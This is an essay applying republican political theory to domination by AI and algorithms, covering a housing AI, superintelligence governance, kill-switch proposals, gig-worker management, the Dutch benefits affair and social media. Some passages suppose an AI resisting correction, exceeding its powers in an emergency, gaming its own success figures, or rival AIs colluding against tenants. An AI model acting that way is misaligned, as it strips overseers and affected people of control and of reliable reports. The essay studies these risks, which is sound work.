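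Most appeals only test whether a decision followed the rules, and in Rosa's case it did. She would need a tribunal that could also strike down the rule. Its members would have to know what else the AI could have done, and if the AI were their only source, they would mostly hear its side of the case. If the tribunal upheld every decision, the AI might be excellent, or the tribunal might be unable to find the AI's mistakes.

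Rosa might not need a tribunal if she could easily leave. In Lovett's earlier work, people who can easily leave a relationship do not depend on it enough to be dominated. Blunt explains that people can be dependent even when leaving is possible, if it would require an unreasonable sacrifice. If private landlords offered similar flats at similar rents, the housing AI would have little power over Rosa, even though she had no vote and understood nothing about how it worked. Her right to leave would be worth little if a private flat would take two-thirds of her wages, or if the private landlords all used the same AI. Nobody could leave a superintelligence that ran the whole economy, except perhaps by giving up everything the economy provided.

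Competition between AI systems would make it easier to leave any one system. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different aims might also check one another, and he acknowledges that this could change his conclusion about domination. But a village between two feuding lords controls neither of them, even if their feud keeps it safe, and the lords may make peace. Rival AIs would give people control only if people could decide which AI got power and the losing AI respected their decision.

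### Voting

If tenants elected the trust's directors, Rosa would share control of the rules. She could campaign for a rule about relatives and seek other parents' support. But she might lose every time, because most tenants have no family in the city and would rather not wait longer for the sake of those who do. This is one reason most republicans don't think majority rule is enough by itself and want people to be able to contest particular decisions as well.

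Voters could also lose control gradually by democratic means. Rost expects that whenever a superior AI did one job well, legislatures would have good reason to give it another. The city might let the AI run its housing, then its schools and clinics, and then its budget, with a majority in favour each time. Elections would continue, but the winners would have less and less to decide. An emergency could speed this up, since few people would object to an AI exceeding its powers to stop an epidemic, and the change would be easy to approve afterwards.

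### Who holds the off switch

The value of an off switch to an AI's subjects depends on who holds it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work the company's models do across its research computers, including during training and testing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop the models if it breaks down itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the wider plan for keeping models under control from training to release. Because OpenAI holds the switch, it may protect everyone from a model that goes wrong, but it gives people outside the company no control over how OpenAI uses its working models.

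A bill in the US Congress would give the government a switch too. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) explains that this means a model has taken a risky action its developer did not intend. In late November 2026, Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

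Citizens have some control over a government department through elections and courts, so on Pettit's view this switch would be better than one that only a company held. But the definition would leave out an AI that ran people's lives exactly as its developer intended, which is the kind of AI Rosa complains about.

Shutting down a whole system is also too drastic a response to most complaints. No official would stop a city's housing AI to move one family closer to an aunt. A right to suspend a single rule would be more useful to Rosa. She might exercise it by collecting signatures from 5 per cent of tenants, with trained staff ready to allocate the affected flats by hand until the trust had reconsidered the rule.

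If AI systems come to matter morally for their own sake, people who could stop such an AI at will would have the sort of power over it that Sparrow fears it would have over them. Making the AI happy to serve would not obviously help. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating AIs with moral status that want only to serve us would impair their autonomy, even if they enjoyed serving and were free to leave, because all their wants would derive from ours. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, compares designing such beings to creating a master race and a race of slaves. Both arguments are about how people design AIs, but a republican who thinks a kind master dominates people would find it hard to deny that a kind human with an off switch dominates an AI person. Requiring good reasons and a fair hearing before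 anyone used the switch might make the power less arbitrary, but it would also delay using the switch in an emergency.

### Rost's six tests

In existing institutions, one safeguard can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but it still has to answer to a committee of legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. Rost thinks a superintelligence would weaken all these checks at once, because they all depend on somebody being able to judge the superintelligence's performance.

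Rost tests this on a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. A constitution restricts it to that role, and human institutions can override or dissolve it and must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. Rost also assumes that it is trying to do its job. He assesses the arrangement on six dimensions and finds that it fails on four because of the gap in ability itself.

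| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it justify itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails; needs new theory |
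| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it broke down? | Fails; better institutions might help |

Courts might enforce the limits of the superintelligence's role, and using several AIs would avoid relying on a single one. Neither change would clarify what contesting a superintelligence's decision could mean, which is why Rost wants new theory for non-domination. Suppose a superintelligence tells Rosa's tribunal that moving her would lead, through forty intermediate steps, to a shortage of nurses in three years. If the tribunal accepts this, it may be because the argument is sound or just because the AI is very good at arguing. If the tribunal overrules the AI, it is guessing. Rosa gets her hearing either way, but it is hard to say that she or the tribunal has controlled anything.

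Rost may overestimate how much theory is missing. Pettit's theory already implies that an AI that could defy any order dominates people, whether or not they understand it. It also implies that an AI does not dominate people if they know what they want from it and can reliably stop it. Andrea would not need to be as clever as Bob to get her keys back. New theory seems to be needed mainly for an AI that people can stop but cannot judge. They would not know when to stop it, and might end up deferring to it about everything.

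### How people control experts they cannot match

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. Rost thinks this is the most promising way to justify government by AI, since people would need to judge only the AI's results. Most patients cannot follow what a surgeon does, but they can ask how many of the surgeon's patients survive. Similarly, tenants could judge some of the housing AI's results, such as how long families wait and how many flats are damp.

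Track records become less useful as an AI becomes more powerful. A superintelligence would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success, and then influence the figures. A housing waiting list might shrink because the AI had housed people faster, or because it had talked people out of applying. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes themselves. Even there, a good record doesn't give people control over the AI, since a kindly master can have an excellent record too. For republicans, a track record matters only if people could act on a bad one.

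People also control experts by setting them against each other. A judge with no medical training can often decide between two doctors who disagree, because each doctor has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A tenants' union could hire an AI from another company to check the housing AI's decisions and explain its objections in plain language. This is probably the best hope of narrowing the gap in ability between the tenants and the housing AI, as long as the two systems do not share blind spots or cooperate against the tenants. The union would depend on its adviser to some extent, but the adviser would have little power over a union that could replace it the next day.

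A third method is to give experts power for a limited time. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was not much more powerful than the other Romans, who could punish him for staying on. An expiring mandate has an advantage over an off switch because nobody has to organise a shutdown. The power ends unless people renew it. The city could reappoint its housing AI every two years and have human staff allocate a tenth of the flats in the meantime, so that it would still have people who could do the job if it decided not to reappoint the AI.

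These methods could give tenants real control over a housing AI whose operator has to obey the courts. With a superintelligence able to resist, they would work only if it cooperated. Rost considers how that might happen. The superintelligence might value being corrected, but ensuring this would require solving the alignment problem. It might also conclude that accepting correction would help it govern well. In both cases people could overrule it only because it let them, and on Pettit's account they would still have a master. Alternatively, designers might build constraints that no amount of intelligence could get around. These would give people control that did not depend on the superintelligence's goodwill, but nobody has shown how to build them.

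## Workers managed by algorithms

Ride-hailing drivers and food couriers already work under automated systems whose operators must obey the courts, so their experience tests how much control the law gives people in practice. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to hire these workers, assign their jobs, set their pay and dismiss them. This practice, called algorithmic management, has spread from driving and delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

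Gig economy companies often say that gig work makes people freer because they can choose when, where and how to do it. Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that this defence relies on a conception of freedom that hides serious threats to workers' liberty, and that the republican tradition makes them easier to see.

### What algorithmic domination is

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022), the political theorists Muldoon and Raekstad hold that someone suffers algorithmic domination if and only if they are subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means the software can give instructions without a person interpreting or approving them first. People may still supervise the software and correct its mistakes.

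On this account the masters are the company's owners and managers, not the algorithm. They act together as a group agent and use the software much as they might use a foreman. Muldoon and Raekstad would say the same about software that needed no human help, because they think the morally important fact is that the bosses chose to install it and keep it running. This is convincing only while the bosses can still stop it, as the housing office could in its first year.

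Long before there were apps, managers controlled information, decided who did which task and how, and rewarded or punished people for the results. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that software increases all three powers. A human manager can watch only so many people at once, while an app can record every trip and change the pay for the next one within seconds. Workers also have fewer chances to reach small compromises with an app than with a supervisor they can talk to.

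### A driver's day

Suppose Daniel drives for a ride-hailing company much like the ones Muldoon and Raekstad describe. When he logs on in the morning, the company's software matches him with a passenger and shows him the trip on his phone. The company can change how the matching works whenever it likes. Daniel may know little about the trip. In a 2016 study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, Uber drivers could see a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip would leave them stranded. Daniel can turn the trip down, but if he does this often, the company may review his account. If he asks why he never gets airport trips, he will probably receive a standard reply. Drivers who want to know more share guesses on WhatsApp.

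At eight o'clock the app shows higher fares in the city centre, and Daniel drives there. The company bases these fares on a prediction of demand that is often wrong. It can also tailor fares and bonuses to each driver to find out what will keep him driving. Daniel can refuse a fare, but he cannot negotiate it or challenge how the company calculated it.

Muldoon and Raekstad treat this kind of pricing as interference because it replaces one of the driver's options with a worse one, but that reason seems insufficient. A customer who offers a plumber less than last week has not interfered with the plumber, and on Pettit's account an offer that you can refuse only adds an option. Their case is stronger if the company penalises drivers for refusing, because a penalty is interference. The company does this if it gives Daniel fewer trips all afternoon because he turned down a bad fare at noon.

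After each trip the passenger rates him. Suppose the company averages his last 100 ratings and reviews any driver who falls below 4.7. Daniel is on 4.72 when a passenger who dislikes his music gives him one star, which replaces an old rating of five. His average falls by

(5 − 1) ÷ 100 = 0.04,

to 4.68. He cannot make the passenger explain the rating or get anyone to check whether it was fair. In a 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, one worker described being "at the mercy of random people", and drivers whose scores fell below 4.7 feared for their jobs. But the passenger can do this to Daniel only because the company chose the threshold and decided that a rating should count whatever the reason for it.

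That night the software flags some of Daniel's trips as possible fraud, and his account stops working. He cannot earn through the app until the company lets him back in, and he may never speak to anybody about it. The company decides what looks suspicious and whether a person checks. What Daniel can contest depends largely on where he lives.

### Pettit's three conditions

Deactivation meets Pettit's first condition, the capacity to interfere, because it removes an option Daniel would otherwise have. It also meets the second unless the law intervenes, because the company writes the rules and Daniel has no control over them. Software makes dismissal easier, since no manager has to face the worker. Pettit holds that domination is worse when interference is easier.

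The third condition concerns which choices the power covers. A student who drives two evenings a month for pocket money could lose the account without much trouble, but if a man borrowed money to buy his car, the company's power may reach his decisions about when to sleep, whether to join a strike and whether to let a drunk passenger into the car. In research in a dozen countries by Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation where Simet and Bacciarelli work, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These drivers could refuse a ride or protect their ratings, but they could not count on doing both. Kramer would call that a lost combination of options, so people who reject the republican theory also have grounds to object.

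### Evidence on deactivation and pay

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Some workers evidently got a decision reversed, which is slight evidence against the claim that drivers have no way to contest a deactivation, though a driver reinstated after three weeks has still gone that long without the income.

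Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. The workers earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage, and more than half had gone a full day in the past year without a proper meal because they couldn't afford one. The survey doesn't show that the algorithms caused the low pay. Most French delivery platforms treat their workers as self-employed, so the minimum wage wouldn't apply even if human managers assigned the jobs. But workers who can't afford to miss a day's work are in a poor position to argue with the platform that provides it.

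### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that relies on an exception must provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in Britain. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court found that several of the companies' decisions counted as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring their probability of fraud and deactivating their accounts.

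Uber argued that a human team in Kraków had investigated each of the deactivated drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Three of the four drivers won their claims for information, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

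The drivers were entitled to an explanation. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the rulings (Metikoš 2023), the companies had to disclose which factors their systems considered and how much weight each carried overall, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that a machine makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority has read the law more broadly.

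An explanation could help Daniel and Rosa correct a factual mistake, but not change the rules. Even an explanation can be hard to get. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

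In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, or about 1.85 per cent of its 2025 turnover. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings, sometimes permanently, with no human involvement. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. The Dutch authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, and Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivation.

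The fine reduces Uber's power somewhat by making one way of dismissing drivers expensive. But PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) stresses that the GDPR does not forbid scoring or deactivating drivers. If someone at Uber had considered each case properly and agreed with the software, the same drivers could have lost their accounts without a breach of Article 22. To try to prevent token reviews, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to do so when warranted.

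In a 2026 class action, the organisation WIE International alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, the kinds of decision Daniel faces earlier in his day. The article may change before courts settle such questions, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of conditions under which companies may leave decisions to machines.

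### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, a law for app-based workers. It presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. By the European Commission's estimate, about a fifth of the people who work through platforms are treated as self-employed when they should count as employees. The directive also regulates the software that manages workers, and some of the rights it grants would give someone like Daniel much more power than others would.

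| Right | What Daniel could do with it | Information or control |
|---|---|---|
| To know how automated systems judge his work | Find out which refusals or ratings count against him | Information |
| To have a human being decide on suspension or dismissal | Put his case to someone before he loses his income | Some control, if that person can overrule the software |
| To have significant decisions reviewed and to contest them | Get a mistake corrected | Control over single decisions, but not over the rules |
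| To have workers' representatives consulted before systems change | Argue against a new pricing scheme | A voice without a veto |
| To communicate privately with other workers | Organise without the company listening | No direct control, but it makes bargaining and strikes easier |
| To be presumed an employee | Claim the minimum wage and other legal protections | Limits on the company that do not depend on its goodwill |

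The presumption of employment has little to do with algorithms, but it probably matters most because it would put Daniel's basic pay under laws he helps control as a citizen. The private channel may matter more than it seems, because a thousand drivers who refuse to log on can get a pricing scheme changed without understanding how it works. The right to an explanation is the weakest on the list, though it makes the others easier to use.

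These rights mean little until governments write them into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 and 23 missed it. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers.

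Laws that arrive late may also be weak. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans, explains that earlier drafts of the directive listed specific signs that a platform controls its workers, but the final text leaves member states to decide when a platform counts as an employer. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

### Leaving, human bosses and fixed rules

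A defender of the platforms could say that Daniel doesn't need any of these rights because he can switch to another app. Pettit has some sympathy for this argument. Muldoon and Raekstad note that he and Robert Taylor believe workers can have considerable control over their work if markets are open and competitive, or if everyone receives a basic income. Muldoon and Raekstad disagree, but they say the dispute is about how the economy works rather than what freedom is.

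Daniel can probably use a second app, and if the two companies are short of drivers, they will have to treat him better. But his good ratings may not go with him, and he still owes money on the car. The couriers in Paris and Bordeaux would hardly work for less than €4 an hour if better jobs were easy to find. Many platform workers are migrants with few other options. For them, leaving mostly means exchanging one master for another. Theorists of structural domination would describe this as domination by the labour market itself.

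Muldoon and Raekstad agree that human bosses can be unfair too, and think that ordinary employees are also under their bosses' uncontrolled power. Some workers nevertheless prefer the app. Shaf Hussain, a food courier in London, says in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025) that the gig economy offers "zero rights and zero protection", but he likes not having a human boss over him and doubts he could ever work for someone again. His preference makes sense, because a foreman who can dismiss people he dislikes is also a master, and a courier who gets away from him has one fewer. The company can still cut off the courier's income, and it now needs fewer people to do it.

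Software might protect workers if it held their supervisors to fixed rules. Suppose a dispatcher gives the best shifts to his friends until the company replaces him with a published formula based on seniority. On Lovett's account, drivers would then be less dominated, although they had no part in writing the formula. Most platforms, by contrast, keep their rules largely secret and can apply different ones to different drivers. Drivers have to follow these rules, but the company can rewrite them overnight.

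A fixed rule can also be a bad one. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to later shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system applied the same rule to everyone, so it treated a courier with flu like one who had overslept. A supervisor with some discretion might have made allowances. But European law relies on human review, and a reviewer who can save or end a driver's job as he sees fit is one more person the driver has to please. Review limits the company's power better if the reviewer has to follow rules that drivers know and someone outside the company can overturn the result.

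### The generous algorithm

Now suppose new directors take over Daniel's company. Their algorithm pays every driver twice the minimum wage, covers sick leave and has never dismissed anyone. Many drivers from other companies apply to join.

Muldoon and Raekstad distrust companies that promise to do better, for three reasons. Such promises have failed in other industries with low-paid workers, they conflict with the company's interests, and they concern how the company intends to use its power rather than whether it has any. The first two are predictions that the imagined company has proved wrong, so only the third still applies to it.

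The argument's force depends on why the algorithm never dismisses anyone. If the directors simply chose this policy and could reverse it in next week's update, they are still kindly masters. If Daniel's contract ruled out dismissal and a court would enforce it, the company would have given up the power to dismiss him. Directors who never meant to dismiss anyone would lose little by signing such a contract, so Daniel could reasonably ask why they hadn't.

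The algorithm would still decide where Daniel goes and how long he waits. The philosopher Tom O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for a power to impose decisions that are each too minor to take to a tribunal but together have a major effect on someone's life. Suppose the algorithm sends Daniel across the city every Thursday evening, when his daughter plays football, because that is where passengers need drivers. The trip pays well, and no court would hear a case about one missed match. If he could turn the trip down without losing anything he would otherwise get, it would be an ordinary offer and this complaint would mostly disappear, though the company would still have the power to start penalising refusals later.

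Drivers who owned the platform could settle the Thursday question themselves. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has written its own software, and worker-owners can choose together the goals such an app uses to assign jobs. Christiaens (2024) also defends worker-owned platforms as a way to put workers in control of the software, but concedes that they face serious challenges. Corporate rivals can undercut them, and Muldoon and Raekstad warn that a co-operative's managers might come to dominate members who don't use their votes. Daniel might also earn half as much at a co-operative, and the other members could outvote him about Thursdays.

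The driver could gain some control without joining a co-operative. The generous company could put its promises into enforceable contracts and let drivers vote on changes to the algorithm. It could do this without cutting anyone's pay, and the drivers might well vote to leave everything as it is.

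## Governments and companies that rule through AI

Daniel can try another app if his company treats him badly, but parents who fall out with the tax office have no other tax office to go to. People can leave a social media company they dislike, but their friends and elected representatives may stay. As with an employer, we can ask which choices these operators can interfere in, who controls them, and whether good intentions would make the people under them free.

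### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Maas thinks writers on digital domination have concentrated on online platforms and neglected AI in hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies. People need these institutions to exercise their basic liberties. A patient who misses treatment because a system underestimated how ill she was may be unable to look for work. Not everyone drives for Uber or uses Facebook, but, as Maas points out in her dissertation, nobody can opt out of the systems that allocate health care and benefits.

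Maas counts it as interference when someone could give you the means to reach a goal but chooses not to. This seems too broad, because a bank that declines to lend you money leaves you with every option you had before. Her argument doesn't need such a broad definition for benefits that people are already legally entitled to. Parents who receive childcare benefit have often arranged their jobs around it, so an agency that stops paying it takes away an option they had.

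The Dutch tax authorities, who administer childcare benefit, adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Dutch citizenship was one factor, and applicants without it received higher scores. The model could change how it worked as it learned from experience. When it selected a family, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The officials who used the scores could not see what information had gone into them.

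The rules made a high score especially dangerous. The authorities could label parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs, and demand large sums back at once. They also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, so they had a reason to keep seizing money whether or not the accusations were correct. Some families lost their homes. Amnesty acknowledges that the model was only part of the cause, and a University of Antwerp summary lists legal, political and socio-economic factors alongside machine learning.

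Amnesty says that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. Not all of them turned out to be victims. The Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, published government figures showing that recognised victims received about €40,400 each on average, and that payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Together these figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents:

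€1,700,000,000 ÷ €40,400 ≈ 42,000.

This estimate covers the whole affair, so it may include parents whom the model never selected. It leaves out children and anyone who didn't apply.

Individual appeals achieved very little. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, and Amnesty found that the legal procedures offered them no effective remedy. The government also failed to act on warnings from whistle-blowers, lawyers, politicians and the National Ombudsman. Publicity worked better, as the affair became a national scandal in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in 2021. The government then promised victims a fixed sum, which Amnesty criticised because it ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination. Individual assessments followed, and about 40 per cent of recognised parents received more than the €30,000 minimum. Staatssecretaris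 van Financiën (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, describes a scheme still in progress in July 2026 and mentions press reports that it may have overcompensated some people.

The payments may repair some of the damage, but parents had no control over the tax authorities while the model was in use. The authorities formally answered to an elected parliament, as republicans usually recommend, but politicians couldn't get meaningful information about the model either. People without Dutch citizenship, whom the model rated as riskier, could not vote in national elections.

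Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and many voters presumably supported it. A better model that ignored nationality and selected only applications with real errors would have harmed fewer innocent families. But if officials could still have suspended payments because of a score that nobody could challenge, parents would still have been at their mercy. A rule that payments continue until an independent judge has seen evidence of fraud would have protected parents better, even with the original model. Officials could then have investigated a family because of a high score, but could not have stopped its payments on that basis alone.

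It is less clear who else the tax authorities dominated. Maas asks whether she, as a native Dutch person without children, was under the system's power. Gädeke's theory suggests that only members of oppressed groups are dominated. If so, Maas was not dominated, and would not have been even if she had children. Maas thinks this view overlooks harms that AI can do to anyone. She traces the problem to an economic order that lets innovators release new technology before society has decided how to control it. In her view, everyone in a digital society is therefore dominated, even when no particular system is interfering with them.

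That explanation fits a chatbot released to the public better than it fits the Dutch affair, in which a public agency chose the model and decided what would happen to people with high scores. It is also very broad. Maas describes the masters as "potential successful innovators", and people who might one day invent something are not an organised group with power over anybody now. Pettit could say more simply that the tax authorities dominated everyone who depended on the benefit, and that Maas would have come under their power if she had applied for it.

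### Social media and public debate

Two articles called *Digital Domination* apply the republican theory to social media. In the first, from 2022, Ugur Aytac argues that social media companies dominate people in their role as citizens. Republicans rely on citizens to watch their government and protest when it goes wrong, and many now do this online. A company that can remove posts and suspend accounts can therefore interfere with one of the main ways people control the state.

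Aytac calls this "quasi-public" domination, because a private company holds the power but the choices at stake are political. A company that lobbies the government is like someone who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave badly, while one that can silence citizens directly is like a second master. Twitter, for example, suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of the Black Lives Matter movement. For Aytac, it doesn't matter whether moderators decide such cases correctly, because citizens depend on their discretion either way.

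A suspended group can move to another site, but most of its audience will probably stay behind. Governments regulate these companies, but Aytac observes that laws against hate speech or incitement use broad terms, so the companies decide what counts. Facebook has set up an Oversight Board that can reverse its moderation decisions, but Aytac replies that users can rely on the board only as long as the company's executives are willing to keep it.

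A defender of the companies could point out that social media has given ordinary people far more ways to reach an audience. Aytac accepts this and compares the platform to a lender. A loan gives the borrower new options, but it may also put them in the lender's power. This is a good reply because republicans ask how much control people have over a relationship now, not whether they were right to enter it.

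Aytac's second argument concerns the algorithms that decide which posts people see. Citizens can reason with their opponents, confront them, or combine the two. An algorithm that promotes whatever provokes the strongest reaction makes reasoning with opponents slower and more unpleasant, and so makes that option harder to choose. The evidence on whether these algorithms divide people is mixed. Aytac concedes that some studies find the effect overstated and that, if they are right, the argument might apply only to the minority of users who hear mainly from people like themselves.

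Aytac holds that the company would narrow citizens' choices even if it meant well. If it decided that outrage was bad for its users and redesigned the feed to reward calm discussion, confrontation would become harder. Someone who opposes racism may reasonably refuse to treat it as one more opinion to discuss politely.

### When influence is interference

Any order of posts makes some kinds of conversation easier than others, which weakens this argument about feeds. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours people who post all day. If that is interference, a company cannot avoid it, and we learn little by calling it that. The argument is more persuasive when a company hides what it is doing. Suppose a woman believes that her 2,000 followers can see her appeal for a demonstration, but the company has quietly stopped showing her posts to anyone. The company has misrepresented her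 options, and she may waste a week on an appeal that nobody reads.

Matthew Hamilton's 2025 article, the second *Digital Domination*, begins with a more private case. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and ruin the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he changes his behaviour to avoid what the algorithm might do. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters a master. The man does lose a combination of options, since he can't both shop openly and count on surprising his partner. But he can solve the problem in two seconds, so the advertisers have very little power over him in this respect.

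Hamilton also argues that feeds can shape what people think and feel. He cites a study run with Facebook's help in which users who saw more positive or more negative posts expressed more emotion of the same kind. Whether this was interference depends on how Facebook did it. A friend can cheer you up without interfering with your options, but a company that secretly adjusts your mood comes closer to manipulation, which Pettit counts as interference. Hamilton accepts that recent research has eased some fears that social media makes people more extreme, but replies that the companies still have the power to influence users. This reply fails if feeds could barely change anyone's beliefs even when a company tried, because users would then have little reason to fear the company on that account.

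Some of Hamilton's political cases do not depend on a theory of influence. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk's company X censored some content at the government's demand. Turkish voters had no say in the company's decision, and a voter who wanted to resist would have faced two masters, a government and a foreign company. Hamilton thinks no single country can hold such companies to account and calls for supranational institutions to do it.

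Hamilton gives two reasons why people can't escape by closing their accounts. Companies such as Google collect data through email and other services that most people need for work. And even someone who leaves every platform will live under politicians whom other users elected. The second reason is too broad, because it also covers ordinary election defeats. If my neighbours read something online and outvote me, I have only lost an election, unless somebody deceived them or silenced the other side. Hamilton accepts that his argument might extend to television and newspapers. Aytac disagrees, arguing that a newspaper owner may have unfair political influence but has no power over what other citizens can say.

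In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) avoids some of these difficulties by starting from power instead of interference. He calls feeds, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots "algorithmic intermediaries" because people use them to deal with one another. Whoever runs an intermediary can make people better or worse off, change their options, and shape what they believe and want. A search company that moves a shop from the first page of results to the tenth exercises power over the shopkeeper in Lazar's sense, even if it removes none of the shopkeeper's options.

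Lazar thinks this kind of power differs from the power of law. A law against assault threatens people with punishment but leaves them able to commit assault. When users of Meta's virtual world complained of groping, the company surrounded each user's figure with an invisible boundary that others cannot cross. Lazar extends this approach to an imaginary city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose people live mostly online and whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there gives orders or punishes anyone, but people can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible.

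Republicans have a further reason to worry about Pre-Emptopolis. People have often resisted bad laws by breaking them in public, and officials have sometimes refused to enforce them. A designer who can rule out disobedience faces neither kind of resistance. Lazar notes that the head of a platform can already change how it treats billions of people without needing anyone else to comply.

Lazar does not want to abolish platforms' power over their users, because people also use platforms to harass and deceive one another, and someone has to stop them. Republican political theorists say much the same about the state. Lazar asks what the power is for, how rules constrain it, and who has the right to hold it. Good intentions answer only the first question. He thinks Meta's Oversight Board often reaches reasonable decisions by good procedures but has no authority to govern, because the company created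 it without asking the people it governs.

Lazar reaches this verdict without accepting Pettit's theory of freedom. He thinks we neither can nor should eliminate every possibility of interference, and prefers to say that power reduces liberty by creating a risk of wrongful interference. He objects to a well-run but unaccountable platform largely on grounds of equality and people's ability to govern themselves together. Someone who finds the gentle giant harmless could therefore still object to the Oversight Board.

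### Whether an AI's values can coerce its users

The companies that train AI models also decide what the models will refuse to do. Lazar says they present alignment as a way to control the model, but that its real target is often the user. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb takes an option away from the person who asked. He adds that the model exercises power too, because it has to interpret its developer's principles, which are too vague and numerous to settle most cases. Anthropic's first list of principles for Claude combined parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with parts of Apple's terms of service.

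Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether such refusals can amount to coercion. They imagine an assistant that won't buy meat because its makers think eating meat is wrong. The assistant leaves meat out of the shopping without ordering anyone to become a vegetarian, much as a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit doesn't go any faster. If this is coercion, the coercers are the people who chose the assistant's values, and the assistant is their instrument. Steingrüber and Baum compare these people to an abusive partner who controls what someone can do with a bank account.

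They conclude that an assistant's refusal to order meat coerces users only if they can't easily get meat another way. A supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody if another one nearby sells meat. But if every shop in town took orders only through the same assistant, its makers would decide what people ate. The same would be true if there were five assistants and all refused. People therefore need assistants with different values, not just different makers.

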